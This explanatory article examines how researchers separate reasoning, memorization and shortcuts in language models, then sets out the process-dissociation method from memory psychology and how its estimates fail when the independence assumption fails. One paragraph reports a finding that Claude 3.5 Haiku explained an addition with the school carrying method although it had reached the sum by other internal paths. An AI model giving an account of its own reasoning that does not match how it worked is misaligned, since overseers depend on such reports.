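# How much of a language model's answer comes from reasoning, and how much from memory or shortcuts

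## What would it mean for part of an answer to come from reasoning?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use such models to answer exam questions, write software and prove theorems. A correct answer looks the same however the model arrived at it. The model may have worked the answer out, reproduced something from its training text, or followed a rule of thumb that happened to fit, and a single answer can involve more than one of these processes.

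Psychologists faced the same difficulty with human memory. One of their methods, process dissociation, estimates how much each of two processes contributes by comparing a test in which both favour the same response with a test in which they favour different ones. Researchers who study language models have also traced activity inside the networks and rewritten familiar questions to see whether scores fall. The numbers from all of this work depend on how the researcher distinguishes reasoning from recall, and on what total a "share" of an answer is measured against.

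### How a language model produces an answer

A model first cuts the question into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers that passes through a stack of layers. Most current models use a design called the transformer, whose layers have two main components. Attention moves information between token positions, and a block of artificial neurons processes the information at each position. The network's weights, which are the strengths of its connections, hold whatever the model retained from training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts wrote, developers run enormous quantities of text through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the predictions are wrong. Nobody writes the model's methods by hand, and no region of the finished network is labeled as, for example,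 "memory" or "logic".

After the last layer, every token in the model's vocabulary has a score as a possible next token. The program converts these scores to probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. It then selects a token, adds it to the text and runs the layers again. Each run through the layers is called a forward pass.

Many recent models write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. Each token of that text becomes input to the next forward pass, so the model can write down a partial result and continue from it. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, uses "implicit reasoning" for steps that stay inside the model's layers and "explicit reasoning" for steps that the model writes out.

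### Three routes to "Austin"

A model can correctly complete the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" by reasoning, by recall or by a shortcut.

Reasoning means reaching an answer through intermediate results that depend on the details of the question. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model that reasons gets from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. If the question names Oakland instead, the intermediate result becomes California and the answer becomes Sacramento.

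Recall means producing an answer, or part of one, that training stored in the weights. If the training text contained this exact sentence, perhaps on a quiz page, the model may be able to finish it without using Texas as an intermediate step.

A shortcut is a rule that uses surface features of a question instead of doing the computation the question calls for, and is right often enough to be useful. One such rule for finding the capital of a city's state would be to name the state capital that appears most often near the city's name in text. This rule correctly gives Austin for Dallas, but it might well give Topeka, the capital of Kansas, for Kansas City, Missouri, instead of Jefferson City.

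These routes can operate at the same time. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the activity of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku on the Dallas sentence and found two-step reasoning that "coexists alongside" a shortcut. When they replaced the model's internal representation of Texas with that of California, the output changed to Sacramento, so the intermediate step did affect the answer.

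This kind of reasoning also involves recall. The model has stored the facts that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas, and it reasons by combining them. An answer can be new to the model even if every fact in it was stored. Anyone separating reasoning from recall therefore has to specify whether they are classifying whole answers or the parts of each answer.

Mathematicians ran into this in January 2026, when AI systems began to solve problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Some of those problems already had solutions in print. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), Problem 397 turned out to be a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that after a system named Aristotle solved that problem, a volunteer with a good record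 of finding earlier solutions searched for one and found none. A public register of such results separately lists AI solutions for which people found comparable literature only afterwards. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts about two dozen of them.

If a problem had an earlier solution, as Problem 397 did, a model could have recalled it or solved the problem afresh. If there was no earlier solution, the model cannot have recalled the whole proof, but it could still have recalled its parts. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, for example, classes Problem 728 as a minor problem that yielded to known methods. But models can produce complete answers that were in no training text. In August 2026 OpenAI released such results from its model Astra on ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, with computer-checkable certificates for all ten.

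### Where researchers draw the lines

Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, instead distinguish memorization, comprehension and reasoning. Memorization means reproducing, almost token for token, a sequence the model has seen before, and it tends to fail when the wording changes much. Comprehension covers factual associations that survive paraphrase. Their example is a multiple-choice question about where Sammy might go if he wants to be where the people are. A model can pick the right option by linking "people" to "populated areas", without a chain of steps.

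They define reasoning more strictly. Starting from an input *x*, the system computes a state *s*₁ = *f*₁(*x*), then *s*₂ = *f*₂(*s*₁), and so on, and stops at the first step *k* where the stopping condition *H*(*x*, *s*ₖ) = 1 holds. The intermediate results must determine both which operation comes next and when to stop. A fixed recipe such as "look up the state, then look up its capital" doesn't qualify, even though it has two steps, because the operations and their number are set in advance.

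Whether the Dallas example counts as reasoning depends on the definition. It counts under the definition given earlier, because the model reaches the answer by way of Texas, and the answer changes when Texas changes. It would also fit the looser description that opens Nwadike and colleagues' paper, in which reasoning is a search for a connection between concepts through intermediate ones. It probably does not meet their formal definition, because a single forward pass has a fixed number of layers and cannot continue for as long as a hard problem requires. They accept that reasoning can be internal in principle, but argue that researchers should look for it in written steps, which outsiders can inspect.

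Ryan Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026) reports a test of how many steps a model can work through in one pass, using questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. He chose facts that rarely occur together, and arranged the questions so that guessing the most common answer would score under 5%. Without a chain of thought, but with meaningless filler text after the question, Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the two-step questions and 34% of the three-step ones. The older GPT-4 answered 9.7% and 3.9%. Every model scored at or near chance on four-step questions. Someone who counts implicit steps as reasoning will see a growing ability to reason in these results, while someone who requires an open-ended search will see models reaching a fixed limit on the steps they can do in one pass.

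Papers also differ on what counts as a shortcut. Lindsey and colleagues include memorized completions, whereas the definitions above treat memory and shortcuts separately. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) counts intuitive judgments based on heuristics as "informal reasoning". *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues that some reasoning consists purely of imitating patterns of reasoning, as when people apply a learned rule without understanding why it works. Under either of these last two views, much of what the definitions above call shortcuts would count as reasoning, so the percentage attributed to reasoning would be higher.

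*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) proposes a practical test that avoids some of the dispute, using two kinds of edit to a question. If a small edit changes the meaning, a reasoning model's answer should change too, while a memorizing model may repeat the old one. If the edit only rephrases the question, a reasoning model should stay correct, while a memorizing model may fail. The test separates reasoning from word-for-word recall well enough, but a model using a shortcut can still pass. For example, the rule "name the capital most often mentioned near this city" works for many rephrasings, and it gives a new and correct answer when Oakland replaces Dallas. The test would reveal the shortcut only if it included a case like Kansas City, where the rule gives the wrong capital.

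### One hundred questions

Suppose now that everyone agrees on the definitions, and that a model uses only recall and reasoning, not shortcuts. The model faces 100 questions. Either process alone could answer 40, only recall could answer another 20, only reasoning could answer another 20, and neither could answer the last 20. The model gives the right answer whenever at least one process can supply it.

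| Questions | Right with recall alone | Right with reasoning alone | Right with both available |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 40 that either process could answer | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 20 that only recall could answer | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 20 that only reasoning could answer | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 20 that neither could answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total: 100** | **60** | **60** | **80** |

The model gets 80 right. Each process alone would get 60, and removing either one costs only 20.

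Reasoning's share of the 80 correct answers depends on how credit is assigned. If each process gets credit for every question it could have answered alone, reasoning's share is 60 out of 80, or 75%. Recall's share is also 75%, so the two add up to 150%. If each process gets credit only for the answers the model would lose without it, each share is 20 out of 80, or 25%, and half of the correct answers are credited to neither process. Both calculations are correct. They differ because either process could answer 40 of the questions, which the first method counts twice and the second leaves out.

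Those 40 answers have no single source in the usual sense. The same problem arises in legal cases where two fires, each large enough to destroy a house, reach it together. The house would still have burned down if either fire had been absent, so neither counts as a cause under the usual test ("would it have happened otherwise?"). Making the shares total 100% requires a rule for dividing the 40 answers. An even split gives each process 40 answers in total, or 50%, and so does the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing joint gains. The rule is a convention, and nothing about any of the 40 questions makes recall responsible for half of the answer.

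The table lists what each process could do, not what it did. On one of the 40 questions, both processes may have run and raised the score of the same token. On another, recall may have produced the answer without any reasoning, even though reasoning could have produced it too. The table's totals would be the same in both cases. We also can't reconstruct the rows from the test result, because a model that recalled 80 answers and could not reason at all would also score 80.

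### Shares of a single answer

So far, a share has meant a number of questions. Researchers who look inside a network often ask instead how much each process contributed to a single answer. Suppose "Austin" gets a score of 10 and its only serious rival, "Houston", gets 3. Suppose also that 6 of Austin's 10 points came from the two-step route through Texas and the other 4 from a stored association.

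The share of this answer that came from reasoning depends on how it is measured. Reasoning supplied 60% of the score. But it made no difference to the output if the program always selects the top token, because Austin would still have 4 points to Houston's 3 without the route through Texas. If these two tokens are the only candidates, Austin's probability starts at 99.9% and falls to 73% without the reasoning route, or to 95% without the association.

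Over a whole test, counting how many answers come from reasoning is also different from measuring how much of each answer does. One model might produce 50 answers purely by recall and 50 purely by reasoning, while another might produce 100 answers in which both routes add equally to the winning score. Reasoning could be said to account for half of the performance in both cases, but the models would behave very differently if something disabled one of the routes.

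### Which share matters for which purpose

A test score is useful mainly as a forecast. If the next 100 questions are equally difficult but no training text contains their answers, the model in the table will get 60 right, the number it can answer by reasoning alone. The 20 answers it loses when reasoning is removed would be a poor predictor of that score, but would help someone decide whether reasoning is worth the extra computation on the old questions.

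OpenAI encountered the forecasting problem with SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of software-repair tasks from public code repositories. It reported in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* that every frontier model it tested could reproduce, for certain tasks, the original human-written fix or exact details of the problem statement. The Decoder, a technology news site, listed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview among these models. OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark. This is good evidence that the models could have used recall on some tasks, but it doesn't show how many of those tasks they could have solved anyway, which is the overlap in the table's top row.

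The table also assumes that recall never interferes with reasoning, but in real models it can. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed a few words in each of 30 well-known riddles to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The solution is that his horse is named Friday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so no trick is needed. Nine models, with their extended thinking modes off, correctly answered 84.9% of the originals and 50.7% of the altered riddles. The pattern reversed among 100 human adults, who correctly answered 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered ones.

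Fascendini and colleagues also gave the models the first 40% of each original riddle and asked for the rest word for word. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original (odds ratio 1.43) and the less likely it was to solve the altered version (odds ratio 0.76). Some of the errors may come from a shortcut, assuming that riddle-like wording calls for a trick, and the design cannot fully separate this from recall of the old answer. Where recall does cause the error, removing it would raise the score, so recall's share of the performance would be negative if measured by how much the score drops without it.

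The reliability of a model's stated reasons varies from answer to answer, so an average over a test can't show whether a particular one is reliable. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly added 36 and 59 using two parallel paths, one that approximated the sum and one that worked out its last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, the model described the school method of adding the columns and carrying the 1. The answer was right and the explanation was a valid way to get it, so a reader with only the text would have had no reason to doubt either.

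## How does process dissociation split one response between two processes?

Psychologists once tried to isolate conscious and unconscious memory by using a separate test for each. In a direct test, people say whether a word appeared on an earlier list. In an indirect test, which doesn't mention the list, they might think of a word that fits a few given letters, and they are more likely to produce one they have recently read. Patients with severe amnesia can fail a direct test and still benefit from their earlier reading on an indirect one. This seemed to support using the direct test to measure conscious memory and the indirect test to measure unconscious memory.

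The psychologist Larry Jacoby argued in 1991 that no memory test measures one process alone. Someone filling in missing letters may notice that a word from a list they studied fits, and use it deliberately. Someone answering a question about the list may say yes to a word only because it feels familiar. Jacoby therefore proposed using a single task to estimate both a controlled process, which follows the person's intention, and an automatic process, which acts regardless of it. In his memory studies, the controlled process is recollection, the conscious memory of having encountered the item. Researchers studying language models usually treat recall of training text as the automatic process instead, and reasoning as the controlled one.

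### Setting the processes against each other

Jacoby's method grew out of an experiment on fame that he published with Woloshyn and Kelley in 1989. Balota (2026) describes the procedure in *Attention, memory and consciousness*. People read aloud 40 names of non-famous people, such as Sebastian Weisdorf. Some gave the names their full attention, while others listened for a target digit as they read. The experimenters then told everyone that none of these names belonged to a famous person. Finally, people judged the fame of a mix of famous names, non-famous names from the list, and new non-famous names.

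Anyone who remembered reading "Sebastian Weisdorf" on the list knew that he was not famous. If the name only felt familiar, people would be more likely to call him famous. After reading the list with full attention, people were less likely to call a non-famous name from the list famous than a new non-famous name, but after reading it with divided attention, they were more likely to do so.

Because the two influences oppose each other, conscious memory of the list can't explain why people accepted more of the old names. It would have made them reject those names. This answers critics of research on unconscious processes, such as Holender, who held that supposedly unconscious effects came from conscious processing that the experimenters had failed to detect.

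This design can show that an automatic influence exists, but not how large it is. People who remember some of the names avoid some of the errors, so the error rate understates how often familiarity alone would have led them to say "famous". Jacoby's 1991 procedure corrects for this by adding a test in which both processes lead to the same response.

### Completing word stems

In the version with word stems, people first study a list of words, one of which might be "elastic". Later they see the stem "ela" and have to complete it. "Elapse" and "elated" would also fit.

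In the inclusion test, the experimenter asks participants to complete each stem with a word from the list or, if they can't remember one, with the first word that comes to mind. Participants write "elastic" if they recollect it or if it comes to mind without recollection. In the exclusion test, the experimenter asks for a word that was not on the list. Participants who recollect "elastic" now write something else, but those who don't may still write it because it is the first word that comes to mind.

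In both tests, the researcher measures the proportion of stems that people complete with the studied word. This gives an inclusion score, *I*, and an exclusion score, *E*. A studied word is a success in the inclusion test and an error in the exclusion test. *Aging and episodic memory specificity* used this design with blocks of 20 words, ten for each test, and allowed 15 seconds per stem. The exclusion test always came second, to limit the use of strategies that people developed during it.

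### Deriving the equations

Let *R* be the probability that a person recollects the studied word when they see its stem, and let *A* be the probability that the automatic process is enough to produce it.

In the inclusion test, the studied word appears if the person recollects it, or if recollection fails and the automatic process supplies it. These two cases can't both happen, so their probabilities add:

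*I* = *R* + probability(automatic process supplies the word and recollection fails)

This step assumes that people always use a word they recollect when the instructions call for it. In the exclusion test, the corresponding assumption is that they always withhold a word they recollect, which leaves only the second case:

*E* = probability(automatic process supplies the word and recollection fails)

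The next step uses independence, the assumption that the chance of one process yielding a response is the same whether or not the other does. The probability that recollection fails is 1 − *R*. If the automatic process is just as likely to work for those words as for any others, the joint probability is the product *A*(1 − *R*), and the two equations become:

*I* = *R* + *A*(1 − *R*)

*E* = *A*(1 − *R*)

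Hirshman (1998), in *On the logic of testing the independence assumption in the process-dissociation procedure*, called independence an extremely strong assumption because a factor such as word frequency could affect both kinds of memory.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives:

*R* = *I* − *E*

The subtraction relies on invariance, the assumption that each process has the same strength in both tests. It does not need independence, because the joint probability cancels out whatever its size. Dividing the exclusion score by the probability that recollection fails then gives:

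*A* = *E*/(1 − *R*)

*E*/(1 − *R*) is the chance that the automatic process supplies a word *given that recollection has failed*. Yonelinas and Jacoby (1996) explain in *Response Bias and the Process-Dissociation Procedure* that this equals the automatic process's overall chance of supplying a word only if recollection and the automatic process are independent.

### A case with 100 words

Suppose *R* and *A* are both 0.6 and the processes are independent. Recollection then succeeds for 60 of 100 studied words and fails for 40. The automatic process could supply 60% of each group, which is 36 of the 60 and 24 of the 40.

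| | Automatic process could supply the word | Automatic process could not | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Recollection succeeds | 36 | 24 | 60 |
| Recollection fails | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| **Total** | **60** | **40** | **100** |

In the inclusion test, people write 84 of the studied words, all except the 16 that neither process supplies. In the exclusion test, they write only the 24 in the lower left cell. The researcher sees only *I* = 0.84 and *E* = 0.24, but can recover *R* = 0.84 − 0.24 = 0.60 and *A* = 0.24/0.40 = 0.60.

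The researcher assumes that the two processes are independent and infers from this that both could supply 36 of the words. Neither test measures this overlap, which made each process's share ambiguous.

As with the 100 questions earlier, *R* and *A* both include the overlap, so they add up to more than 1. The inclusion equation splits the score into 60 words for recollection and 24 for the automatic process, but only by counting the whole overlap as recollection. "The automatic share" could therefore mean 60% of all the words or 24 of the 84 that people wrote.

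*A* also includes lucky completions, since some people would complete "ela" as "elastic" without having seen the list. Debner and Jacoby (1994), in *Unconscious Perception*, treat this baseline as adding to the effect of the earlier exposure. If *A* is 0.6 and people who never studied a word give it 40% of the time, studying contributed 0.2. Researchers who only want to compare two conditions can skip this subtraction if the baseline is the same in both.

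### What divided attention changed

The equations will turn almost any two scores into two estimates, so Jacoby needed evidence that the estimates reflected real processes. To get it, he changed something that should affect only one process. Dividing people's attention while they study a word should impair later recollection, which depends on noticing and encoding the word, but should have little effect on automatic influences.

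Jacoby, Toth and Yonelinas (1993), in *Separating Conscious and Unconscious Influences of Memory*, tested this with word stems. People read some words with full attention and others while monitoring a series of digits. For words read with full attention, the inclusion score was higher than the exclusion score, so the estimate of recollection was above zero. For words read with divided attention, the two scores were equal, so the estimate was zero. People still gave these words more often than the baseline, and the estimate of automatic influence was nearly identical in the two conditions.

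The automatic estimate depended heavily on how closely a word's form at study matched its form at test. Later work repeated the main pattern. According to Balota, a review by Jacoby and colleagues covered 20 studies that compared conditions such as full and divided attention, or younger and older adults. On average, the estimate of recollection differed by 0.24 between conditions, and the automatic estimate by 0.002.

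Researchers assume independence when they calculate the estimates, so it may seem circular to treat the estimates' separate behavior as support for independence. Debner and Jacoby replied that researchers choose the manipulations in advance, on other grounds, so the predictions can fail. In one of their own experiments, they flashed a word briefly before showing its stem and expected a shorter flash to reduce only conscious perception, but it reduced unconscious perception too. In three further experiments, dividing attention reduced only the conscious estimate. The failed prediction shows that the equations don't always produce a neat separation, although, as Hirshman pointed out, a constant *A* doesn't prove independence.

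The pattern also varies with the type of test. When people recalled words without any cues, McCabe, Roediger and Karpicke found in *Automatic processing influences free recall* that dividing attention lowered the recollection estimate but did not change the automatic one. But in recognition tests, where people judge whether a word is old or new, Yonelinas (2001) found in *Consciousness, Control, and Confidence* that divided attention greatly reduced recollection and also reduced familiarity somewhat, though not always significantly. The 1993 result, in which the automatic estimate stayed almost perfectly constant, therefore does not hold for automatic memory in general.

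### From memory to judgment

The equations can be applied to any task, not just a memory task, in which two processes favor the same response in one version and different responses in another. In *Automatic and Controlled Components of Judgment and Decision Making*, Ferreira, Garcia-Marques and colleagues (2006) built such tasks from well-known problems about probability.

In one of these problems, psychologists have interviewed 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and someone draws one description at random. Dan is 45, conservative and careful, has no interest in politics, and enjoys carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles. Is he more likely to be an engineer or a lawyer? In this exclusion version, the shortcut of judging by resemblance favors "engineer", because Dan sounds a little like one, while using the proportions favors "lawyer". The inclusion version has 70 engineers and 30 lawyers,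 so both processes favor "engineer".

The researcher counts the answer "engineer" in both versions. *R* now stands for rule-based reasoning, which here means deliberately using statistical information such as the proportions. *A* stands for heuristic reasoning, which here is mostly judgment by resemblance. The word-stem experiments change only the instructions, whereas this design changes only the problem, so the two versions have to be alike in every respect except which answer the statistics favor.

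Ferreira and colleagues ran four experiments on students, using the Dan problem and similar ones. In another of these problems, students chose between two prize draws, the larger of which had more winning tickets but a lower chance of winning. In each experiment, the researchers changed something that should affect only one of the processes.

| What changed | Rule-based estimate (*R*) | Heuristic estimate (*A*) |
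|---|---:|---:|
| Instructions: rely on intuition → think like a scientist | .10 → .33 | .70 → .76 |
| Number to keep in mind: one digit → seven digits | .35 → .23 | .77 → .78 |
| Earlier problems: neutral → ones where the description deserved to win | .32 → .30 | .70 → .83 |
| Earlier problems: neutral → formal reasoning exercises | .33 → .44 | .81 → .81 |

The researchers averaged estimates for individual students, so the figures differ slightly from what the equations give for the average scores.

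Two of the experiments show that inclusion problems can distinguish effects that look the same on exclusion problems alone. Keeping seven digits in mind instead of one raised the proportion of heuristic answers on exclusion problems by 11 points, from .46 to .57. Practice on problems where the description was better evidence than the group sizes also raised it by 11 points, from .42 to .53. In one of these practice problems, a person drawn from a group of 80 men and 20 women had breast-fed children and had two X chromosomes. The digits barely changed the inclusion score, which went from .80 to .79, but the practice raised it from .74 to .83. Under the equations, the extra heuristic answers therefore reflect weaker rule use in the digit experiment and a stronger heuristic in the practice experiment.

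Some results in the table are weaker than others. The experiment on instructions compared two groups of only 19 students, and the effect of the formal exercises on rule use was not significant at the usual threshold (*p* = .08). Ferreira and colleagues also had to drop students who never gave a heuristic answer to an exclusion problem, because *E* is zero for them and the equation then sets *A* to zero however strong the heuristic might be. These students made up 2.5% of the sample in the experiment on instructions but 34.6% in the one on formal exercises. The researchers found the same pattern when they pooled the answers and included these students.

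### Which process wins a conflict

The equations so far give the controlled process priority. If the two processes produce different responses, the person gives the controlled one. This priority is logical, so both processes can start at the same moment. The automatic one determines the response only when control fails.

The Stroop task seems to work the other way around. People see a color word printed in colored ink and must name the ink's color. When the word "blue" appears in red, the habit of reading interferes with saying "red". In 1994, Lindsay and Jacoby adapted process dissociation to this task. They used trials where word and ink match as the inclusion test and trials where they differ as the exclusion test, and set a response deadline so that people would make enough errors to analyze.

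In this version, the automatic process, word reading, has priority over color naming. Word reading determines the response with probability *A*, and color naming succeeds with probability *R*. On a conflicting trial, a person names the ink correctly only if word reading does not determine the response and color naming succeeds, so the probability of a correct answer is *R*(1 − *A*). On a matching trial, either process gives the right answer, so the probability is *A* + *R*(1 − *A*). The difference between the two scores is therefore *A* instead of *R*.

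In one experiment, Lindsay and Jacoby varied how often the word and the ink color conflicted. In the figures Balota reproduces, the estimate for word reading was .56 when most trials matched and .30 when most conflicted, while the estimate for color naming hardly changed (.84 and .88). When they instead made the colors harder to see, only the color-naming estimate changed. The two estimates can therefore move separately in this task too. But the drop for word reading shows that circumstances can still affect an "automatic" process.

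In a task that Payne introduced in 2001, people see a Black or a White face and have to identify an object as a gun or a tool. A racial stereotype can favor the right answer or the wrong one, depending on which face is paired with which object. Later work by Payne and colleagues found that the version with control first consistently accounted for the results better than the version in which the stereotype has priority, as word reading does in the Stroop task. If control comes first, *A* measures a bias that decides the response only when the effort to identify the object fails.

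The choice of which process takes priority can change the conclusions drawn from the same scores. Suppose *R* and *A* are both 0.6 and the processes conflict on 100 trials. With control first, the controlled response appears on 60 trials and the automatic one on 24. Putting the automatic process first reverses these numbers. Ferreira and colleagues also analyzed their four experiments with the automatic process first, and most of the pattern disappeared. For instance, keeping seven digits in mind no longer affected rule use, and the formal exercises appeared to weaken the heuristic slightly instead of strengthening rule use. They preferred the version with control first because its results matched their predictions. That is a reasonable way to choose between two models, but the same results then can't serve as a fully independent test of those predictions.

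### Processing trees

Both versions are multinomial processing trees. Such a tree forks wherever a process can succeed or fail, and each path ends in a response. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance of taking it, and adding the probabilities of all paths that end in the same response gives the predicted rate of that response. In the inclusion test, for example, one path to "elastic" goes through successful recollection and has probability *R*. Another goes through failed recollection and a successful automatic process, and has probability (1 − *R*)*A*.

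Researchers can reorder the forks or add new ones, then check how well each tree reproduces the observed responses. When Ferreira and colleagues did this, the tree with control first and the tree with the automatic process first both fitted three of their experiments adequately, so the fit did not show which process had priority. Only the tree with control first fitted the experiment in which students practiced on problems where the description was the right basis for the answer.

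Guessing is a common reason to add a fork. In Jacoby's first experiment with the procedure in 1991, people read one list of words and then heard another. In the inclusion test, they were to call a word old if it came from either list, and in the exclusion test, only if they had heard it. The score on each test was how often they called the words they had read old. But people also call some words old that were on neither list, so part of each score may come from guessing.

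Buchner, Erdfelder and Vaterrodt-Plünnecke proposed a tree in 1995 in which people guess when both recollection and familiarity fail. If *g* is the chance of guessing "old" in the inclusion test and *h* is the chance in the exclusion test, then:

*I* = *R* + (1 − *R*)[*A* + (1 − *A*)*g*]

*E* = (1 − *R*)[*A* + (1 − *A*)*h*]

The rates at which people accept new words supply *g* and *h*, so there are four observed rates for four unknowns. In data from Yonelinas, people taking the inclusion test accepted an average of 77% of the words they had studied for meaning and 19% of new words. In the exclusion test, they accepted 14% and 11%. The original equations give *R* = .63 and *A* = .38 for these averages, while the equations with guessing give *R* = .61 and *A* = .28. In these data, the correction hardly changes the estimate of recollection but lowers the automatic estimate by about a quarter.

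Researchers still use processing trees to study recognition memory. *Animacy enhances recollection but not familiarity*, for example, mixed 104 studied words with 52 new ones and gave the inclusion and exclusion tests to different people.

Yonelinas and Jacoby objected to how this tree handles familiarity. In the tree, a studied word either feels familiar or doesn't, and people accept new words only by guessing. They favored a model in which every word has some degree of familiarity, studying a word raises it, and people accept any word above a threshold they set. A new word can then seem familiar enough to accept. This model accounted well for how people's acceptance of old and new words changed with their confidence, while the tree did not and gave distorted estimates of both processes. Yonelinas and Jacoby advised designing experiments so that people are equally willing to say "old" in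 the conditions being compared, unless the study is about that willingness.

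## What happens to the estimates when the two processes are not independent?

Researchers who use the equations must assume how much the two processes overlap. If the overlap differs from what independence implies, the estimate of the automatic process is wrong. Psychologists have argued since 1995 about whether these errors are large enough to matter in real experiments.

### The equations without independence

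Let *B* be the probability that both processes could supply the studied word. Whatever the relation between the processes, the two scores are:

*I* = *R* + *A* − *B*

*E* = *A* − *B*

*I* − *E* still equals *R*, so dependence does no harm to the estimate of the controlled process.

The estimate of the automatic process becomes (*A* − *B*)/(1 − *R*). It reflects only the cases where recollection fails, and those may not be typical. If the words that people fail to recollect are also the least likely to come to mind automatically, the formula underestimates *A*. Rearranging it shows by how much:

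estimated *A* = *A* − (*B* − *RA*)/(1 − *R*)

The term *B* − *RA* is the actual overlap minus the overlap that independence predicts. Since the formula divides this difference by 1 − *R*, a given difference causes a larger error when recollection is more common.

The earlier example of 100 questions shows how sensitive the estimate of *A* is to a small departure from independence. Recall is the automatic process and reasoning is the controlled one. Suppose someone could build an exclusion test in which successful reasoning always blocks the recalled answer. The recalled answer would then appear only on the 20 questions that recall alone could answer, so *E* is 0.20, while *I* is 0.80. The equations correctly give *R* = 0.60, but they give *A* = 0.20/0.40 = 0.50, although recall could answer 60 of the questions. If the two processes were independent, there would be 36 questions that either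 process could answer by itself. The example has 40, and those four extra questions lower the estimate of *A* by ten percentage points.

Larger departures from independence can produce almost any result. In the next table, *R* and *A* are both 0.60 in every row, and only the overlap changes.

| Overlap (*B*) | *I* | *E* | Estimated *R* | Estimated *A* |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
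| 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 0.36 (independence) | 0.84 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

The overlap can't be smaller than 0.20, because two groups of 60 words out of 100 must share at least 20. With that minimum overlap, the automatic process would supply every word that recollection misses, and the estimate of *A* would reach 1. If both processes supplied exactly the same 60 words, nobody would make an exclusion error, and the estimate of *A* would fall to 0.

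### False differences between conditions

Researchers often care less about the exact value of *A* than about whether it changes between conditions. A constant error would have little effect on these comparisons, but the error depends on *R*, which is usually what the experimenter is trying to change.

Suppose people study some words briefly and others for longer. In all three rows below, five out of six recollected words could also have come to mind automatically.

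| Condition | True *R* | True *A* | Overlap | *I* | *E* | Estimated *A* |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Short study | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Long study, *A* unchanged | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Long study, *A* higher | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

If longer study improves only recollection, the estimate of *A* falls from 0.50 to 0.25. A researcher would report that longer study strengthened recollection and halved the automatic influence, even though the automatic influence had not changed.

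The last row has the opposite problem. Longer study strengthened the automatic process from 0.60 to 0.70, but the estimate stays at 0.50. Moran and Goshen-Gottstein (2015) warn about this kind of masking in *Old processes, new perspectives*. The masking matters because Jacoby and his colleagues offered a constant *A* as support for their equations.

### Easy words and hard words

Dependence can arise without either process influencing the other. Some words may simply be easier than others for both processes.

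Suppose half the words on a list are easy, with *R* and *A* both at 0.9, and half are hard, with both at 0.3. The processes are independent within each half.

| | Easy words | Hard words | All words together |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| *I* | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| *E* | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Estimated *R* | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Estimated *A* | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.375 |
| True average *A* | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

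The equations give the right answer for each half of the list but the wrong one for the whole list. With 50 words of each kind, recollection fails for 5 easy words and 35 hard ones. The estimate of *A* comes entirely from these 40 words, so it mostly reflects the hard ones.

This is aggregation bias, the error that arises when researchers estimate the processes from data pooled across items or people that differ. If the processes are independent for each word, the size of the bias depends only on how much *R* and *A* vary across words (the standard deviations σ*ᵣ* and σ*ₐ*), how strongly they correlate across words (ρ), and the average *R*.

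estimated *A* = average *A* − ρσ*ᵣ*σ*ₐ*/(1 − average *R*)

In the example, both standard deviations are 0.3 and the correlation is 1, so the error is 0.09/0.40, or 0.225. If the words that were easy for one process were hard for the other, the correlation would be −1 and the estimate would be too high, at 0.825. If the words differed in only one process, there would be no error.

The two processes can also be correlated across people, since someone with a good memory may do well on both. This makes it risky to pool participants. Calculating *R* and *A* separately for each participant removes that problem, but each estimate still pools all the words that participant saw.

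### Longer study and a weaker automatic process

Curran and Hintzman (1995), in *Violations of the Independence Assumption in Process Dissociation*, reported the false pattern in real data. In a series of word-stem experiments, they varied how long people saw each word. Longer presentation raised the estimate of *R*, as one would expect, but lowered the estimate of *A*. There is no obvious reason why seeing a word for longer would make it less likely to come to mind automatically. They concluded that the fall was an artifact of assuming independence, and they found correlations between *R* and *A* in each experiment.

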